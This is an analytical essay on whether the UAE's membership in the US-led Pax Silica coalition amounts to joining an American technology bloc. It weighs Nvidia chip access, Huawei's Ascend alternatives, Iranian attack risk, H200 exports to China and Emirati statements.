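Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, was more pessimistic, warning that the change might slow talks on Gulf data centres and chip access. Nvidia had reported no change to any deal by 19 November, according to EconoTimes. The larger danger to the UAE is probably what Washington has learned about Nvidia's other customers. Johnson mentions reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have ended up in China. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are getting Nvidia hardware into China. Each such case makes it harder for officials to defend licence-free sales, even to buyers with a clean record.

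The UAE also competes with American companies for the same processors. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, more than double that of a year earlier. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack, the reported 500,000 chips a year for the UAE would cost $25 billion, or about 6% of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales at that quarter's rate. Nvidia could fill such orders, but losing them would have little effect on its sales if American customers wanted the chips instead.

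The UAE could lose chips to American customers. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia defeated in 2025, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. It was not aimed at the UAE, and extending it to friendly countries would upset many allies. It is more likely that companies will choose to install chips in the United States instead, without any official refusing the UAE. Most of the campus's planned tenants are American companies that also build at home, and when chips are scarce, OpenAI could install the next 50,000 in Texas.

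### The risk of another attack

War is the only threat to the UAE's access on which Abu Dhabi and Washington want the same outcome, though neither fully controls whether it happens. Iran's attacks on Amazon's buildings in March showed that data centres are large, fixed and fairly soft targets. Khazna has just finished two buildings that could hold about 100,000 chips, so about $5 billion of hardware could soon be on a single site near an American air base.

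Closer ties with the United States may raise the risk of an Iranian attack. Iran named Stargate UAE as a possible target, presumably in large part because of the project's American owners and users. Each additional American company at the site strengthens the UAE's bargaining position but also makes the site a more attractive target for Iran.

The reported plan to spread the campus over several sites would limit the damage from a single strike, but it would require more buildings, guards and cables. It would do less to reassure investors. Insurers commonly exclude war from ordinary property policies, so someone else has to bear that risk, and a tenant with sites in the United States may prefer not to. If fighting resumes, American companies could choose to cut the UAE's supply long before BIS took any action on licences.

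### Huawei's chips as a fallback

If American supply shrank, the UAE would look first to Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the best-known AI chips that Washington does not license. AMD and Cerebras could protect the UAE from problems at Nvidia, but they sell under the same American rules.

Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's. The Ascend 910C, which Huawei began selling in large numbers in 2025, performs about 800 trillion calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, compared with roughly 2,500 trillion for each processor in Nvidia's GB300 system. G42 would need about 110,000 Ascend 910Cs to match the 35,000 chips of its first authorisation. Huawei compensates by wiring many chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 and outperforms an Nvidia rack of 72, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it used about four times as much electricity.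 Abu Dhabi has spare power, so it could handle that better than most buyers. It would have more trouble rewriting software made for Nvidia's chips.

Huawei's next generation of chips does not obviously close the gap. In September 2025, Huawei published plans for the Ascend 950, due in 2026, to perform about 1,000 trillion calculations a second in a lower-precision format. A GB300 processor performs around five times as many in that format. Huawei again planned to compensate by using more chips, this time linking more than 8,000 of them.

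Supply is the bigger obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Kessler had an interest in giving a low figure, and Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Replacing 500,000 GB300s a year would take about 1.6 million 910Cs. Chinese companies also want these chips, and the smuggling of Nvidia hardware suggests that Huawei has not met their demand. Analysts cited by EconoTimes also pointed to limits in Chinese manufacturing and software.

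In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and that the Emiratis had shown no interest. No large Emirati order seems to have followed. A few thousand of these chips would in any case be too few to run a national AI programme.

Using Ascend chips also carries legal risk under guidance that BIS issued in May 2025. BIS first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, but soon softened this to a warning about risk. The guidance named three models, the 910B, 910C and 910D, and allowed companies to acquire them for testing. Anyone who used them for anything else without permission risked fines, prison or the loss of export privileges, which means a ban on receiving American technology.

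That last penalty would be ruinous for G42, and it makes a gradual switch very hard. If the company installed 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips as insurance against losing access to GB300s, it could lose that access as a result. A threat by the UAE to replace American chips with Huawei's is therefore not credible today. The UAE would give up a large supply of the best processors for a small supply of worse ones, and would probably lose its American tenants as well.

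A smaller move is more plausible. A ministry could rent time on Ascend chips in a data centre in China, or a new Emirati company with no American business could buy a few hundred for Arabic chatbots. Either would annoy the US government, and buying the chips would test how far BIS would enforce its guidance against a friendly state. The purchase would also give Emirati engineers practice with Huawei's software, which would be useful if relations with the United States worsened.

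The threat to turn to Huawei would become more credible if Washington cut off the UAE's supply of American chips. A company that has already lost those chips has much less to fear from a ban on receiving them, and even slow Huawei processors would be better than empty data centres. American officials can therefore use the supply to keep Huawei out of the country's data centres only while they keep most of it flowing.

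## Whether membership amounts to choosing a technology bloc

The UAE's dependence on American chips does not by itself show that it has joined an American bloc. Germany, a NATO member, got more than half of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. Writers on Pax Silica tend to use "alignment", "hedging", "dependence" and "bloc" loosely, so some of their disagreement about the UAE is about what these words mean.

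### Four relationships and how to tell them apart

Scholars of the Gulf mostly define hedging by contrasting it with other strategies. *Caught Between, Embedded Within* (Faheema, 2026), a Singaporean working paper on the Gulf states' relations with the United States, Iran and Israel, contrasts it with commitment to a single alignment. *Gulf Foreign Policy Amid Escalation & Alliances* (Al-Jufairi, 2026), a brief for the Fiker Institute in Dubai, places it between alliance and defection and treats it as a matter of degree. Almost any mix of policies fits definitions this broad, so it helps to ask what each relationship would look like in practice.

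| Relationship | Meaning | What would show it in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | A state backs one power's policy because it wants to | Turning down a better Chinese offer when no American rule or threat requires it |
| Hedging | A state keeps working ties with two rivals so that neither can dictate terms | Paying extra to keep a second partner available |
| Dependence | A state cannot replace what another supplies at a bearable cost | Giving way when that supply is at stake, and rarely otherwise |
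| Bloc membership | States supply one another with key technology and restrict a rival's part in it | Emirati rules against Chinese suppliers that match other members' rules |

The same act can fit several rows of the table. G42 removed its Huawei servers after American officials demanded that it break with its Chinese partners. This is good evidence of dependence and weaker evidence of alignment. The mobile operators e& and du, which had no American approval to lose, kept working with Huawei, as would be expected if G42 acted out of dependence.

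The UAE's entry into BRICS in 2024 is better evidence of hedging than Masdar's purchases of Chinese solar panels. Membership in BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, has largely diplomatic value to the UAE. The solar panels are poor evidence because Masdar would probably have bought them even if the United States and China were on excellent terms.

### The argument that the UAE has chosen

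The case for saying that the UAE has picked the American side has four premises:

1. Pax Silica has China as its target.
2. By signing, the UAE accepted that aim.
3. The UAE has paid a cost to comply.
4. Leaving would now be expensive.

Few commentators set out all four, but each premise has supporters.

#### Premise 1: China is the target

Most outside analysts accept that membership amounts to choosing a technology bloc. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a Carnegie India commentary of 3 March, Bhandari (2026) presented the coalition as part of an effort to spread American technology, "particularly as a means to contain Chinese-origin technologies". Gabai (2026) called it a "containment architecture" in *From Pax Americana to Pax Silica*, published by GIS on 30 March. Li Zheng, one of the Chinese scholars Global Times published in February, also saw an American attempt to reorganise the industry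 around Washington.

Pax Silica's aim of reducing "excessive dependencies" in minerals almost certainly refers to dependence on China. China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and made 94% of sintered permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency data in an Al Bayan column of 18 November 2026.

The best objection to equating membership with choosing a bloc is that competing with China differs from excluding it. In spring 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* accepted that the coalition exists to compete with China, but argued that its stated goal of building an economic order differs from telling members not to do business with Beijing. It noted that people in the Trump administration disagree about China, and that some of the president's allies in the technology industry see the country as a business opportunity.

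The State Department's draft letter of August, which urged signatories to "choose deliberately", gives the premise some support. Some officials evidently wanted more than competition. But the letter was a response to Kazakhstan joining a rival organisation, not to members buying Chinese goods. The premise is true if it means that Pax Silica aims to reduce reliance on China. There is much less evidence that it aims to cut members off from China, which is closer to what the argument requires.

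#### Premise 2: signing accepted the aim

The best evidence that membership amounts to choosing a bloc comes from the UAE's ambassador in Washington. In *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, Al Otaiba (2026) said on 8 May: "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging." He said that joining Pax Silica "was a choice", and so was leaving OPEC, the oil exporters' group. The UAE had left OPEC a week earlier, after nearly 60 years. He also said the UAE was driving the coalition together with the United States. On 1 July the Emirati commercial attaché, Almheiri, also said "all in", but only about artificial intelligence.

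Other Emiratis deny that the country has taken a side. Eight days after the signing, Ebtesam Al Ketbi, who heads the Emirates Policy Center, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, wrote in The National that the objective "is not to choose sides" but to keep flexibility (*In a fragmented world, strategic autonomy is the UAE's North Star*, 2026). AlSaeed's *From innovation to digital sovereignty*, published in Gulf News early that year, argued that taking part in Pax Silica does not imply strategic dependency. AlSaeed's *When geography loses its meaning* rejected the theory that small states must anchor themselves in one bloc, citing the UAE's BRICS membership and its trade with China and India.

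The ambassador and the columnists contradict each other less than it seems. Al Otaiba was speaking about technology to an American audience and announcing the arrival of the first advanced chips, so he had good reason to sound committed. Al Ketbi was writing about foreign policy as a whole.

Abu Dhabi's crown prince had also visited China weeks before the speech. *Agile Power*, published in Manara Magazine by a Cambridge-based forum in May 2026, interpreted the visit as "calibrated leverage", a reminder to Washington not to take Abu Dhabi for granted. If that is right, the UAE was hedging in the strict sense while its ambassador denied it, though his denial is easier to believe if it covered only technology.

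The comparison with OPEC also weakens his point. A government that leaves an organisation after six decades because its interests have changed could leave a non-binding coalition much more easily.

The signature may simply have recorded a preference the UAE already had. In July 2025, six months before the UAE signed, the Middle East Institute said that it and Saudi Arabia had shown "a clear preference for the U.S. stack". Calabrese's *AI and the U.S.-Gulf Tech Axis*, published that year by the Arab Gulf States Institute, described an emerging American-Gulf axis in AI. Saudi Arabia apparently belongs to this axis without having signed anything. The second premise therefore holds for advanced AI but not for trade or diplomacy, and the signature adds little to the evidence for it.

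#### Premise 3: the UAE has paid a cost

Washington approved 70,000 advanced processors for the UAE and Saudi Arabia only after G42 broke with its Chinese partners, according to *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground*, an article in the Indian magazine The Week (5 June 2026). ORF Middle East's *The Gulf's Critical Minerals Balancing Act* adds that major Emirati and Saudi firms pledged to divest from Chinese partnerships, and that Chinese AI and chip companies are slipping into secondary roles in the Gulf.

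G42's break with Chinese technology was not a result of Pax Silica membership, because the company announced it in December 2023, two years before the coalition existed. In return, G42 got Microsoft's investment and eventually chips. A sacrifice made for membership would have to come later, such as an Emirati company turning down a Chinese contract in 2026 for the coalition's sake. No public example seems to exist, and several Chinese projects have grown since January.

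Countries often choose sides before they sign anything, and G42's sacrifice could be seen as the UAE doing so. The sacrifice was real, but it shows what the UAE will give up for chips and is weak evidence of what it would give up for the coalition.

Membership may also make the UAE more likely to be attacked in a war. On 27 February 2026, the day before the strikes on Iran began, CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warned that a conflict could endanger the Gulf's new AI infrastructure. Faheema argues more broadly that the relationships that protect the Gulf states also expose them to attack. Iran did name Stargate UAE as a possible target. But the UAE had hosted American forces for decades, so Iran would very probably have fired on it even without Pax Silica.

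#### Premise 4: leaving would be expensive

The UAE could withdraw from the Declaration without breaking any legal obligation, although doing so would alarm the officials who decide whether it gets chips. Giving up American technology would harm the UAE far more, because it has no comparable source of processors and has invested heavily in the companies that use them. Almheiri wrote that Emirati institutions and infrastructure "are built around this partnership", and that Core42 was tripling its data-centre capacity in the United States.

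High exit costs show dependence, but they don't prove membership in a bloc. If they did, the UAE would belong to a Chinese bloc too, because the Gulf would also find it expensive to leave China. Al-Jufairi puts goods trade between China and the six Gulf monarchies at $297.9 billion in 2023, compared with about $80.1 billion with the United States.

A counterargument is that the UAE accepted its dependence knowingly. In the Belfer Center paper *The UAE Transforming into a Middle Power Through Effective Strategies* (April 2026), Al Ketbi writes that difficulty getting advanced technology and chips had greatly limited the country's room for manoeuvre, and that it "ultimately decided to align itself with the United States in this domain". The UAE made a real decision, even though its alternatives were poor. But choosing American technology does not by itself mean siding with the United States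 on anything else.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would need one more assumption, that there is a bloc to join.

### H200 sales and the idea of a closed bloc

In January 2026, Justin Varghese wrote in Gulf News of a "bloc" whose members would get preferred access to advanced chips and AI systems. Non-members would face tighter export controls, and the United States would keep a lead of about 18 months over its rivals. None of this is in the Declaration, but it describes a closed bloc clearly enough to compare easily with what Washington does.

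US policy already no longer matched that picture when the article appeared. On 13 January, the day before the UAE signed, BIS posted a rule that made it easier for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 processor (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). BIS would now decide export applications for the chip case by case, instead of reviewing them with the expectation of refusal. The US made this change in the same week that it recruited two Gulf states to the coalition it leads.

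The conditions were strict, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Sellers had to show that the exports would not delay American orders, and that the exported chips' total computing power would be at most half of that shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to check every shipment. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where a 25% tariff gave the government a share of the proceeds.

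The easier review seems to cover only buyers inside China and Macau. According to ArentFox Schiff, BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports, transfers and sales to Chinese-headquartered companies, which probably means their branches elsewhere. If so, Alibaba would have had a better chance of getting an H200 in Hangzhou than in Dubai, even though the UAE is a Pax Silica member.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy. Even so, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 American chips for Chinese companies by May.

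These sales fit a ranked bloc much better than a closed one. An H200 is about two-fifths as fast as a GB300 processor at the precision commonly used for training, and it reached the market more than a year earlier. China could apply for the older chip under heavy conditions, while the UAE was getting the newer one and, from July, its approved buyers needed no licence. This is close to the moving gap that Varghese described. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China will put part of this ranking into law.

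### Other members that trade with China

A closed bloc would also limit its members' technology ties with China, which for several members are closer than the UAE's. South Korea, a founding member, is home to Samsung, which makes much of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix, which makes much of its working memory in Wuxi. Gabai thinks that South Korea and Japan may come to resent losing Chinese customers to export controls while American firms keep their own exemptions.

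Singapore, another founder, trades more with China than with any other country and hosts one of TikTok's two headquarters. In November 2025, a month before Singapore signed, its national AI programme released a language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, much as MBZUAI had done in Abu Dhabi. No American official seems to have objected publicly. BIS imposed a licence requirement on Singapore a year later, but it concerned who would use the chips, not the country's trade with China.

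India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, and Bhandari expects it to keep hedging against crippling dependence on the United States. Indian companies may prefer cheap Chinese hardware to the local suppliers their government favours. Yet India, for its own reasons, has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, while the UAE has not. By that measure alone, India would belong more fully to the American bloc than the UAE does, though it depends far less on American protection.

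Trade with China therefore does not distinguish the UAE from other members, but rules against Chinese suppliers might. Britain and Australia both decided to bar Huawei from their 5G networks years before Pax Silica. Li Zheng predicted that members would gradually write American controls into their own laws, which is what a bloc would require. The UAE appears to have no such law, and the countries that do have one did not need the coalition to pass it.

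Gabai expects Pax Silica to settle into a core that coordinates closely and an outer group that takes part loosely. He calls the result "less coherent than a bloc", and that description fits the evidence better than calling it a closed bloc or an empty declaration.

### Whether members help write the rules

Emirati writers often answer the charge of dependence by arguing that membership brings influence. AlSaeed called joining a "calculated entry into the heart of rule-making". Nofar Ramoul expanded on the idea in the Al Bayan column, published three days after the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. She argued that members will now negotiate which technologies deserve protection and on what terms equipment, knowledge and capital may move. In her view, countries that pay for the supply chain and run parts of it will have a say in those terms.

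Ramoul cited a financial commitment that predates Pax Silica. In October 2025, the Abu Dhabi state investor ADQ committed $600 million to a critical-minerals consortium with the US government's development finance agency and funds run by the investment firm Orion. The partners initially committed $1.8 billion in total. Ramoul also pointed out that the November text counts ports as critical infrastructure, which makes the Emirati companies that run ports around the world more important.

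The UAE may well shape rules on minerals and shipping, where it has money and expertise to offer. It has much less influence over chip rules, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes. The bureau's November rule applied to Singapore even though Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica. The UAE successfully lobbied for better treatment in July, but it did so directly with the White House, not through Pax Silica.

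The UAE may also struggle to become a joint exporter of AI. The Atlantic Council found that foreign companies appeared to be ineligible to join consortia bidding under the Commerce Department's AI export programme. Gabai distinguishes allies, which help to design and govern the technology, from clients, which get access under rules that others set and can lose it. His core group is the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, which had not signed Pax Silica when he wrote. He leaves out the UAE, although it had already signed.

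G42's monitoring system is the best counterexample. The UAE Embassy says the system uses cryptography to track every computing job on the company's American chips and lets US partners check in real time who is using them. If the rest of the coalition adopted it, as Jacob Helberg has suggested, an Emirati company would have designed part of a common standard, although that standard would cover how buyers prove to Washington that they are complying with its rules.

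### The Israeli dimension

Some commentators thought the main news was which countries had signed together. On 13 January 2026 The Week wrote that Pax Silica was interesting because it put Israel and Gulf states in one technology-based economic deal. Two days later Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* linked the UAE's signature to efforts to normalise relations between Israel and the Gulf through shared industrial parks and AI hubs. The New Arab was more critical, reporting on 23 January that the framework bypassed unresolved political issues, including Israel's conduct in Gaza.

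Gabai considers Pax Silica an extension of the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements in which the UAE and Bahrain established relations with Israel. This interpretation fits Qatar better than the UAE. Qatar has no diplomatic relations with Israel, so joining an economic coalition with it was new. The UAE already had an embassy in Tel Aviv and a free-trade agreement with Israel. Israel's help with air defence during the war then brought the two countries much closer than any declaration could.

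The coalition's main projects so far are in investment, customs and a Philippine industrial zone, and none specifically connects Israel with the Gulf. The India-Middle East-Europe Corridor, a planned trade route through both, would do so more directly, and it has come up in Pax Silica discussions, according to The New Arab. But the route would cross Saudi Arabia, which has no formal relations with Israel and was probably still outside the coalition in early December.

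Even a completed corridor would not show whether the UAE had sided against China. According to Al Ketbi's paper for the Belfer Center, the UAE also takes part in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and sees the corridor as part of diversifying its economy, not as a challenge to Beijing. Closer ties with Israel are a separate change in Emirati policy, which the UAE could pursue with or without Chinese technology.

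### Aligned in AI, hedging elsewhere

Al Ketbi said in January that the UAE did not want to choose sides and in April that it had aligned with the United States on advanced technology. Both statements can be true if a country can choose sides sector by sector. Faheema cites research that describes the Middle East's alliances as "liquid", meaning states cooperate on particular issues without forming fixed blocs. Around June, Middle East Online called the Gulf's approach "structured non-alignment", though it used the name Pax Silica for an era of computing power, not just the coalition.

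The division works partly because the two powers offer different things. China isn't offering the UAE air defence, for example, so the UAE doesn't have to choose between American and Chinese protection. Jonathan Fulton, a specialist on China's relations with the Gulf, told the Hoover Institution that China's presence there is overwhelmingly economic, and that Gulf governments are reluctantly deepening their commitment to the United States, the only country able to protect them on a large scale. Leber (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise described long-standing US security partnerships alongside China's growing economic influence.

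Kristian Coates Ulrichsen of the Baker Institute told Gulan, a Kurdish outlet in Iraq, that no Gulf state had yielded to American pressure to take sides over China. That seems right for trade and diplomacy, but it is too strong for advanced AI, where G42 yielded to that pressure while the UAE's national security adviser was its chairman.

In AI, the UAE has tried to spread its risks among Western partners. In February 2025 it agreed with France to build an AI campus and data centre, with investment of up to $50 billion, according to the Belfer Center paper. It also signed a $40 billion partnership with Italy covering AI and energy. These deals give Abu Dhabi more political partners and more sites for computing. They do less to reduce its dependence on American chips, since Nvidia is a partner in the French campus.

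The UAE can therefore align with the United States on advanced AI and still hedge between Washington and Beijing in trade and diplomacy, as long as Washington treats these areas separately. Al-Jufairi warns that Washington increasingly regards some Chinese links in technology, AI and security as incompatible with close cooperation. He advises each Gulf state to set its own red lines, and lists telecoms among the sensitive sectors. The UAE has so far set narrower limits, which cover chips and the data centres that house them.

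The UAE has previously restricted Chinese activity in response to American security concerns without cutting its wider ties to China. In 2021 it halted construction at a Chinese-run site in Khalifa Port, near Abu Dhabi, after American officials warned that the site had a military purpose. Its trade with China continued and grew.

The San Francisco Declaration's broad notion of critical infrastructure could make it harder for the UAE to keep its telecoms contracts with Chinese companies separate from its access to American chips. If the declaration's working groups agree on common checks for suppliers, a Huawei contract for 6G could affect that access. In January, Al Ketbi wrote in The National that non-alignment between Washington and Beijing was "becoming more costly".
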